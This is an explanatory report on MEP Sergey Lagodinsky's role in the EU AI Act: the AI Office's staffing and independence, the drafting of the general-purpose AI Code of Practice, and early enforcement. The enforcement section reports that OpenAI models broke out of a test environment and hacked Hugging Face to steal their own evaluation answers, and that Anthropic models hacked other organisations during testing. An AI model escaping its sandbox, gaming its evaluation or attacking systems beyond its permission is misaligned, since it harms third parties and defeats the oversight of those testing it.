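# Sergey Lagodinsky on the implementation of the EU AI Act and the AI Office

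## Lagodinsky's role and what the AI Act left to be decided

Sergey Lagodinsky is a German lawyer and Green politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. He helped negotiate the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and has since commented on how the European Commission implements it. In June 2024, a few weeks before the Act entered into force, the Greens/European Free Alliance group (Greens/EFA) elected him a vice-chair.

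When a draft law reaches the Parliament, the responsible committee appoints a rapporteur to lead work on the text, and the other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Lagodinsky was the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, held the same post in the internal market committee (IMCO). According to *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a profile by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, the German Greens' political foundation, the two negotiated the Act together for the group.

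After the vote, he continued to work on the Act through a different committee. His author page at The Parliament Magazine, *Sergey Lagodinsky*, lists him as the legal affairs committee's representative in the Parliament's working group on the Act's implementation and enforcement. According to the European Parliament's *Sergey Lagodinsky*, he was also rapporteur for that committee's February 2026 opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act later that year.

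On 13 March 2024, the day the Parliament adopted the Act, Greens/EFA (2024) published comments from both negotiators. Lagodinsky called the law a "quantum leap" and listed what he thought the group had won, including bans on emotion surveillance of students and employees, fundamental rights impact assessments for some users of AI, and environmental obligations. He conceded that the protections against facial recognition could have been stronger. He did not mention general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into many products. The best known are those behind ChatGPT. Van Sparrentak did mention them, promising that the largest would have to be "fully tested before entering the EU". Lagodinsky and the Commission would disagree over these models in 2025.

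### Who makes the law and who applies it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, then amend and adopt them as co-legislators. After adoption, the Commission and national authorities are responsible for implementation. A member of Parliament who negotiated a law has no special standing at that stage.

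*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished products. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate legal entity. A European AI Board with one representative per member state advises and coordinates.

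### The duties on general-purpose AI models

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whatever the model's size. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider has four main duties:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
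- It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

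Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under the legal definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security,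 fundamental rights or society as a whole. In 2025 the co-legislators' negotiators and the drafters of the Code of Practice read this definition differently.

According to RGPD's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The open-source exception does not apply. Van Sparrentak's phrase "fully tested" is right that testing is required but could mislead readers about who does it. The company tests its own model, and Article 55 does not require an authority's approval before release.

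### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

A model can fall under the stricter rules by two routes, both set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The first applies if the model has "high impact capabilities" as measured by suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Since such measurement is hard and open to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* uses a hundredth of that number, 10^23 operations, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose in the first place.

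The figure is useful because a company can calculate it in advance. Under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, so the duty can arise before training has finished. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a provider can rebut the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the provider may do so by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk despite crossing the line.

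The second route is designation, in which the Commission decides that a model below the threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include size and reach. It can also change the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

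### What the Act left open

Articles 53 and 55 do not, on their own, specify exactly what a company must do. They require it to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", without identifying which ones, and to write a "sufficiently detailed" training summary, without defining how much detail is enough. They also don't set the level of remaining risk at which the company should hold a model back.

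This is partly because the model rules came late. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with particular practices and uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The Parliament then asked for binding duties on the models themselves. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, a release from the time of the negotiations, welcomed the Parliament as the first to call for "strict and binding rules" for models like ChatGPT. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments argued instead for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The final text combines binding duties with a voluntary code that helps companies show they meet them. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed such a code in its version of the law. It was added during the trilogue, the closed talks between the Parliament,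 the Council and the Commission.

There were also reasonable arguments for general wording. Detailed technical rules would have been out of date within a year or two, and companies can often find a cheaper way to reach a given level of safety than a legislator can prescribe. But whoever supplies the detail afterwards decides much of what the law requires.

The Act provides several instruments for that. The strongest is a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. No such standard for general-purpose AI models existed in 2024. The Commission can also issue guidelines, which set out its reading of the law. Until a standard is available, Article 53 lets providers rely on a code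 of practice.

### How a code of practice comes about

Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating the code. The Office may invite providers of general-purpose AI models and national authorities to help draw it up. Civil society organisations, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process", a formally weaker role. The Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types and sources of systemic risk and the measures for assessing and managing those risks. Providers choose whether to sign. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can sign only the part on Article 53.

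Signing the code has a modest legal effect. Providers that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but they don't get the presumption of conformity that a standard would bring. Refusing to sign is legal, but a provider that refuses has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

The next step is the adequacy assessment, the official judgement on whether the code covers the obligations. In the 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and the Board made this assessment together. The same paragraph allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision on how a law applies. Approval would give the code "general validity" throughout the Union, a phrase the Act did not define. On the strongest reading, compliance would then have been judged only against the approved code, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

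The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that option, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and so do not strictly need approval by an implementing act. It also clarified that a positive adequacy assessment is enough, since the original text referred to an "approved" code without making clear who had to approve it. The current text, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 56*, leaves that assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The member states' representatives on the Board, who previously shared in the assessment, now advise on it.

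The Commission could also have written common rules itself if nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. Even companies that disliked the prospect of a code had reason to prefer it to rules written by the Commission.

These provisions leave most of the open questions to the Commission. Its AI Office steers the drafting, judges the result, and then enforces the duties that the code interprets. The Parliament or the Council can block a Commission decision to change the 10^25 threshold, but Article 56 does not mention the Parliament. A member of the Parliament who thought the code departed from the political agreement had to rely chiefly on persuasion and publicity.

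### The timetable

The Act applies in stages, and the 2026 amendment moved some of them.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices start to apply |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
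| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI systems start to apply, in two groups (originally August 2026 and August 2027) |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that special rules cover models on the market before August 2025. For newer models, the duties were binding for a year before the Commission could punish a breach. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, the Commission can now request documents, get access to models for evaluation, issue orders to correct or reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

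Lagodinsky's interventions of 2024 and 2025 all came before that date. He could criticise the Commission's preparations, its hiring and what it was letting into the code, but it had not yet made any enforcement decision against a model provider for him to attack or defend.

### The evidence for his views

Lagodinsky's position has to be pieced together from documents of unequal weight. Interviews and signed articles are the most direct evidence of his views. In April 2025 he published an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine opposing the Commission's move to abandon the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm from AI. Press releases also quote him, but in them he speaks for his group as well as for himself. His written questions to the Commission, read with its replies, put both sides on record. A complaint shows what he was prepared to pursue through a formal procedure.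 The legal affairs committee's 2026 opinion is weaker evidence than his title of rapporteur suggests, because a committee votes on such a text and can change it.

Attributing views to Lagodinsky requires the most care with joint letters. Some of the sharpest criticism of the Code of Practice appears in letters he signed with members of other groups, including conservatives and liberals who disagree with him on much else. His signature shows that he agreed with a letter, but not that he wrote it or would have chosen the same emphasis alone. Public statements by his fellow negotiators, including van Sparrentak, count as his only if he joined them.

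## The AI Office's staff and independence, 2024 to 2026

The AI Office is a directorate inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. Its head answers to the department's director-general, who answers to the commissioner for technology. Henna Virkkunen has been the commissioner since December 2024.

This arrangement raises a question about the Office's independence, because the Commission has aims besides enforcing the Act. It wants European companies to adopt AI faster, and it negotiates on trade with the United States, whose government objects to EU penalties on American firms. According to the Commission's page *European AI Office*, the Office itself both supports the development and adoption of trustworthy AI and protects people against risks. Officials with both tasks may hesitate to make a decision that would delay a popular model.

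There is still a good case for placing the Office inside the Commission. The Commission could start with people it already employed, whereas a separate agency would have needed its own legal basis, management and budget. EU case law going back to the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 also limits how much discretion the institutions can hand to outside bodies, and judging whether a company has reduced a systemic risk far enough takes a lot of discretion. A place inside the Commission doesn't rule out tough decisions either. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law shortly before its AI powers began. President Trump responded that the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". The commissioners decide whether to risk a similar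 reaction over an AI model, however strong the Office's case.

### The choice of director

Before the Office had a head, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) asked the Commission how it would choose one, in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, a priority question of 11 April. The three members of Parliament came from different political groups; Svenja Hahn is a German liberal and Axel Voss a German conservative. Lagodinsky did not sign the question. The signatories wanted an international expert who understood both the technology and its governance, and who would "stand strong in the face of unprecedented lobbying efforts". They also asked how the Commission would attract such people and whether the candidates would appear at public hearings before the Parliament.

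In mid-May the post was still vacant. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, would not discuss the selection. On 29 May the Commission announced the Office's structure and put Lucilla Sioli in charge, according to Euronews' *AI Act* coverage page. Sioli already ran DG CONNECT's directorate for AI and digital industry. She knew the law and the institution well, but she was not the outsider the three members seem to have had in mind.

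Advisory bodies outside the Commission provide some scrutiny, but one of them, the Advisory Forum, started late. Applications to join the Forum, which represents companies and civil society, closed in September 2025. In April 2026 a group of organisations wrote to Sioli about the delay and the lack of information on it (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). The Forum did not hold its second meeting until 16 November 2026.

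### Staff numbers and hiring

Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called the Office "massively understaffed". He counted about 85 people in December 2024, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act. A year earlier, the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the Act, and Voss suspected that the total included people with other jobs, such as international coordination. He wanted more than 200 in the compliance and safety units alone by the end of 2025.

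Voss also claimed that Britain, with more than 150 people in its AI Safety Institute and no AI law to implement, had five times the EU's capacity. He was comparing the whole British institute with part of the EU's AI Office. The institute had less than twice the Office's total staff.

The Office kept growing, but slowly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, traces much of the problem to pay. Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay very little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal member, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with those for AI expertise. The EU's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more, while the British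 institute can pay above normal civil service rates.

Recruitment faced obstacles besides money. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office can recruit only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. By August 2025 the institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year.

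The Office attracted some strong candidates, including researchers from Oxford and the British institute and a recruit from Google. Its senior posts were harder to fill. In autumn 2025 it had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the European Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

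In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, prompted the Polish conservative member Piotr Müller to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports Virkkunen's reply that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A Commission official gave Soares a more exact breakdown in July. The published counts do not all measure the same thing:

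| Date | Whole Office | Part of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 implementing the Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | no figure | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | more than 40 in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | 34 in regulation and compliance, 38 in AI safety | Soares |

The compliance and safety teams together had 72 people in July 2026, 38 of them in safety. This was just over a third of what Voss had wanted seven months earlier. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but according to Soares, these were only a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the two teams, the total would be 110. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the Office as already expanding by 38 people.

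Outside experts can make up part of the shortfall. The scientific panel has 60 members. The Commission also wants to use specialised AI safety firms, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). But the Office's own staff still have to judge these experts' findings and turn them into a case that would survive in court.

### What Lagodinsky said about resources and influence

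Lagodinsky himself has said little on record about the Office's staff, budget or director. The clearest evidence of his view is a letter of 18 May 2026, which he signed with Voss, van Sparrentak and two Social Democrats, Brando Benifei and Kristian Vigenin. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the five told the Commission that the Office's "resourcing trajectory" did not match the scale and complexity of its tasks. By signing, Lagodinsky supported the general complaint about understaffing, but he did not commit himself to Voss's figure of 200 or to a view on whether the Office should sit inside the Commission.

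In July, when enforcement was about to begin, Lagodinsky spoke about a shortage of capital rather than staff. "This is the moment the AI Act enters the geopolitical stage," he said in remarks carried by The Next Web. He said Europe still lacked "the capital to finance our own alternatives". He had taken a similar line in the Parliament's debate on Mythos, where his group colleague Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access to the model. Lagodinsky called for a European "AI defence shield" using technology from companies such as Mistral, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. The demands for capital and staff are compatible, but more European capital would not give the Office more inspectors.

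Lagodinsky's most direct comment on industry influence concerned an appointment outside the AI Office. In June 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe advises Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on how to speed up the use of AI in industry. The role is unpaid and runs until the end of March 2027. He has no part in enforcing the Act, but Virkkunen is also responsible for the AI Office.

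During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, Siemens had just lobbied to exempt much industrial AI from the Act. POLITICO collected reactions in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*. Lagodinsky's was fairly mild: "Policies should serve the interest of the European people, not industry alone." Van Sparrentak went further, saying that people who had fought against AI rules for themselves would now decide how Europe integrates AI. Benifei accepted that Siemens's lobbying was legitimate but thought the appointment sent "the wrong political signal".

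The Commission replied that it had checked for conflicts of interest and found none. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Snabe agreed to suspend his advisory roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, but that the Commission saw no conflict in his position at Siemens. Its spokesperson said the adviser was there for "the other side", innovation, which always went with regulation. That describes the job fairly but does not explain what would keep Siemens from gaining privileged access, which Benifei and 40 other members asked in a written question. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page from 12 November, records a complaint by four civil society organisations about the appointment.

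### Enforcement since August 2026

Days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

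Before 2 August, the Office depended on companies' cooperation, and it and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Mythos. The Commission can now require access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can also commission independent evaluations that include access to a model's source code. The Office has opened a confidential channel for people working with AI companies to report violations, and another for firms that build on the companies' models.

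By October the Commission was looking into the incidents at both companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a model attacking another company's live systems is being tested in those conditions. The companies could answer that they never meant to test it there. A lot may also depend on whether the model was already on sale in the EU.

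Lagodinsky had raised a related issue a year earlier, when he asked the Commission how the Act would apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he named autonomous operation and misuse among the risks. According to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Virkkunen's reply left unclear whether an agent always counts as an "AI system" under the Act. This uncertainty matters less than it seems for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the duties on general-purpose models apply to the model underneath the agent.

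In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

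By late November, the publicly known steps against the two companies had thus not gone beyond requests for information. Voss had already said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Less than four months is a short time to investigate a company and give it a fair hearing, so the absence of a fine proves little about the Office's resolve. Its choice of cases may reveal more. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the Office to focus its few staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models, and suggests starting with risks such as cyberattacks. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting all the Office's resources to cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights.

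An open letter to EU leaders, also described in Uuk's November newsletter, calls on the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of Parliament, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures on computing power and evaluation results.

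## The drafting of the Code of Practice and the letters of 2025

Lagodinsky signed two letters to the Commission about the Code of Practice, in March and July 2025. He and his co-signatories objected that companies following the Code would have to do less than the AI Act requires. Other members of Parliament had been pressing the Commission about the Code since the summer of 2024.

### The first drafts

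The first dispute was over who would take part in the drafting. In July 2024 the Commission planned to start with model providers alone. A group of MEPs wrote that this could let the companies define the practices "on their own terms", and asked the AI Office to include civil society, academics and other businesses. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) names only Benifei among the signatories, so the letter is not evidence of Lagodinsky's view. Later that summer the European Commission (2024) invited all these groups to apply by 25 August. The letter may have contributed to this, though Article 56 already allowed for wider participation.

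In September three members asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs of the drafting groups and how the chairs could produce an adequate code in so little time. Euronews (2024) identifies them as Voss, Hahn and van Sparrentak, the same three who had asked about the AI Office's director in April. Lagodinsky was not among them. The Commission had not answered by 30 September, when about 1,000 participants were due to meet online for the first plenary.

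Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. They received 354 sets of comments on the first draft, presented in mid-November 2024, and 336 on the second, presented on 19 December. Benifei told the internal market committee in December that some measures in the first draft had to be "clarified and strengthened", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

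According to Fortune, both drafts treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that companies should consider. The first also named large-scale disinformation, which the second replaced with large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. None of this was settled, and the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that the experts might have left a passage unchanged only because they had not yet got to it.

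### The third draft

The experts published their third draft on 11 March 2025. In it, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, divided the risks into two lists. Every company with a systemic-risk model would have to assess four risks:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
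- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over a model

The other list, headed "for potential consideration", included risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment. The drafters called some of the risks they had left off the mandatory list serious, but thought they were better handled by other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

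For the four mandatory risks, a company had to define tiers of severity, including a level it would treat as unacceptable. Tiers were optional for the other listed risks, so a company could follow the Code without stating what level of discrimination would stop it from releasing a model.

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, pointed out that independent assessors only had to examine the risks that the company itself had identified. If the company left out discrimination, the assessors had no duty to question the omission. In a joint letter available from CDT (2025), civil society groups added that companies could refuse to give the European developers building on their models information about risks the companies had not selected.

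### The letter of March 2025

On 25 March eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen. Five were sitting members of the Parliament: Benifei, Voss, Hahn, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky. Two, Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov, were former members. The eighth, Carme Artigas, was a former Spanish minister who had negotiated for the Council during Spain's presidency. She signed as a negotiator, and the Council took no position in the letter.

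The signatories cited the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, and its definition of systemic risk, which names "fundamental rights" alongside public health, safety and security. They concluded that the companies with the most influential models must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and complained that the third draft made this "suddenly entirely voluntary". They imagined a provider that adopted more extreme political positions or made it easier for foreign governments to manipulate an election.

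The Act sets out which models fall under the stricter rules and, separately, what the providers of those models must look for. The signatories argued that the drafters had confused the two and used the capability test for models to decide which harms mattered. In their view, once a model was in the stricter class, its provider should have to assess any systemic risk, with no further filter for severity. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess a set list of risks. The comparison is limited because that law does not tie systemic risk to advanced capabilities.

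Finally, they cited judgments of the EU's Court of Justice under which only the legislature can adopt a law's essential rules, and called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret the agreed text through a code. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not respect the Act.

The argument about lawmaking is weaker than it sounds. A voluntary code cannot change Article 55, and the drafters wrote that a gap in the Code would not release a company from its duty to assess systemic risks. The case law would have mattered more if the Commission had approved the Code by an implementing act, as it still could at the time. But the letter writers were right to worry about the practical effect. Companies would consult the Code first, and the AI Office would check whether those that signed it were following it, so an omission could last for years before a court had reason to look at it.

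"Entirely voluntary" was also an overstatement. The third draft required companies to select other systemic risks if these were reasonably foreseeable and "specific to" the model's high-impact capabilities. But the drafters had invited the misreading by describing these in their summary of changes as "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A company could have cited that sentence to justify ignoring them.

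### The meaning of systemic risk

The drafters had a serious legal reason for the condition. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The letter quotes later parts of the definition but not these words. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. So the legislators put capability into the definition of the risk, and the drafters can hardly have confused two separate tests by applying it. If any harm to fundamental rights from a powerful model counted, the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would have no function.

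Suppose that a chatbot with tens of millions of European users runs on a model in the stricter class and advises women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. On the letter's reading, the provider must assess this bias because it affects the right to non-discrimination on a large scale. Under the third draft, the provider would ask whether the bias was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. If a small model from three years earlier gave the same advice, the provider could answer no and end its assessment.

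The final Code falls between these positions. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept four specified risks that every signatory must assess. But it now listed non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes among the examples that companies "will draw upon" when they compile an initial list of possible risks. Companies then analyse each risk on their list and decide which are systemic. Being specific to high-impact capabilities remains an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk.

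| | Must the provider consider discrimination? | When must it assess and mitigate it as a systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2025 | Yes | Whenever the model is in the stricter class and poses the risk |
| Third draft | "As appropriate" | If the risk is foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final Code | Yes, when it compiles its initial list | If the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale |

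The chatbot's provider would thus have to consider the salary advice under the final Code, but it might still conclude that the bias was an ordinary defect rather than a systemic risk. Much depends on whether "specific to" covers only harms that less advanced models cannot cause, or also harms that greater capability makes worse. CDT cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If the salary bias grew with scale in the same way, the provider would have trouble dismissing it as an ordinary defect, even under the third draft.

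Other parts of the Act give some support to the looser reading. Recital 110, part of the law's explanatory preamble, mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks, although a recital cannot override an article. The Commission can also place a model in the stricter class because of its reach. If only the harms of frontier capabilities counted, the provider of such a model might have little to assess beyond the Code's four specified risks.

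The other laws the drafters mentioned do not fill the whole gap either. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will not apply before December 2027, cover tools that sort job applications, but probably not a general chatbot that gives advice on salaries. CDT notes that even where those rules apply, the maker of the finished product only has to manage risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. It may be unable to correct a bias in someone else's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

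The signatories therefore had a good case against treating risks to fundamental rights as optional, but a weaker one for including all of them automatically. Courts interpret a law by its text, context and purpose and give little weight to what negotiators later say they meant, so the signatories' account of the negotiations does not settle the question. Their account had more political weight because they came from four political groups and included the Council's former negotiator.

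The response was cautious but not hostile. A Commission spokesperson told Fortune that the Commission would answer in due course and "reserves its position" until the final draft. Schaake welcomed the suggestions on wording. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and came away thinking that "there is space for improvement". The letter may have influenced the later change on fundamental rights, but CDT and other groups had asked for much the same thing.

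### The final text and the letter of July 2025

The drafters missed the 2 May deadline. On 9 July, the day before the Code came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported that MEPs from several groups had sent the Commission written questions. They criticised the weakening of provisions on assessing and mitigating risk and "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency. The MEPs were Lagodinsky, Benifei, Voss, van Sparrentak and McNamara, according to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also asked how the Commission could claim due process if it had not consulted the Parliament on the changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

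The published drafts support part of the complaint about transparency. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with redactions. A safety framework sets out how a company manages systemic risks in general, and a model report applies this to one model. The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The final Code keeps this condition, but requires only summaries and exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

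So the final Code still had a clause on public transparency, and the biggest retreat had come in March. The five may have been reacting to an intermediate version. The European Writers' Council, in *Code of Practice*, describes a Commission presentation that pointed to the deletion of public transparency, and says writers and human rights groups then urged Virkkunen to restore it. If the drafters restored the clause at the last moment, the members' complaint was accurate for the version they had seen but not for the published text.

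The charge about risk assessment is harder to judge. The third draft, published in March, required companies to assess systemic risks during development, at milestones they had defined before training began. The final Code loosens this rule for the training period by allowing "lighter-touch" evaluations at points companies choose and justify, followed by a full assessment before release. But it is stricter than the third draft on fundamental rights.

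Two of the five, Benifei and McNamara, also welcomed the result. On 16 July, as co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act, they praised the Code as a workable balance and called on all providers to sign it. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) notes that they acknowledged the pressure from lobbying and geopolitics. Benifei told Andrews that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse to ignore the Code. A member could object to the late cuts and still prefer the Code to no code. However, the co-chairs' welcome can't be attributed to Lagodinsky just because of his membership of the working group.

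### Industry access and influence

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the drafting. They interviewed insiders, analysed lobbying papers and concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the Code. Kroet summarises their evidence in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Model providers, including 15 US companies, could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. In the workshops open to civil society, publishers and smaller firms, participants were mostly limited to upvoting questions and comments with emojis.

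A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used "the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which promised dedicated workshops to providers and member states, while the chairs planned extra ones for civil society and companies that build on the models. Providers did have a channel of their own. There were reasons to meet them separately, since they know how they test their models, would have to carry out the measures, and have a stronger formal role under Article 56.

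It's much harder to show that this access changed the text. The third draft had fewer mandatory risks and lighter publication requirements than the second, and the drafters gave legal reasons for both changes. Elsewhere they cited "stakeholder feedback" without saying whose. Interviews can establish what participants saw and believed, but proving influence would require connecting a company's request to a particular change and ruling out other explanations. The return of fundamental rights to the final Code suggests that the companies' critics could influence the text too.

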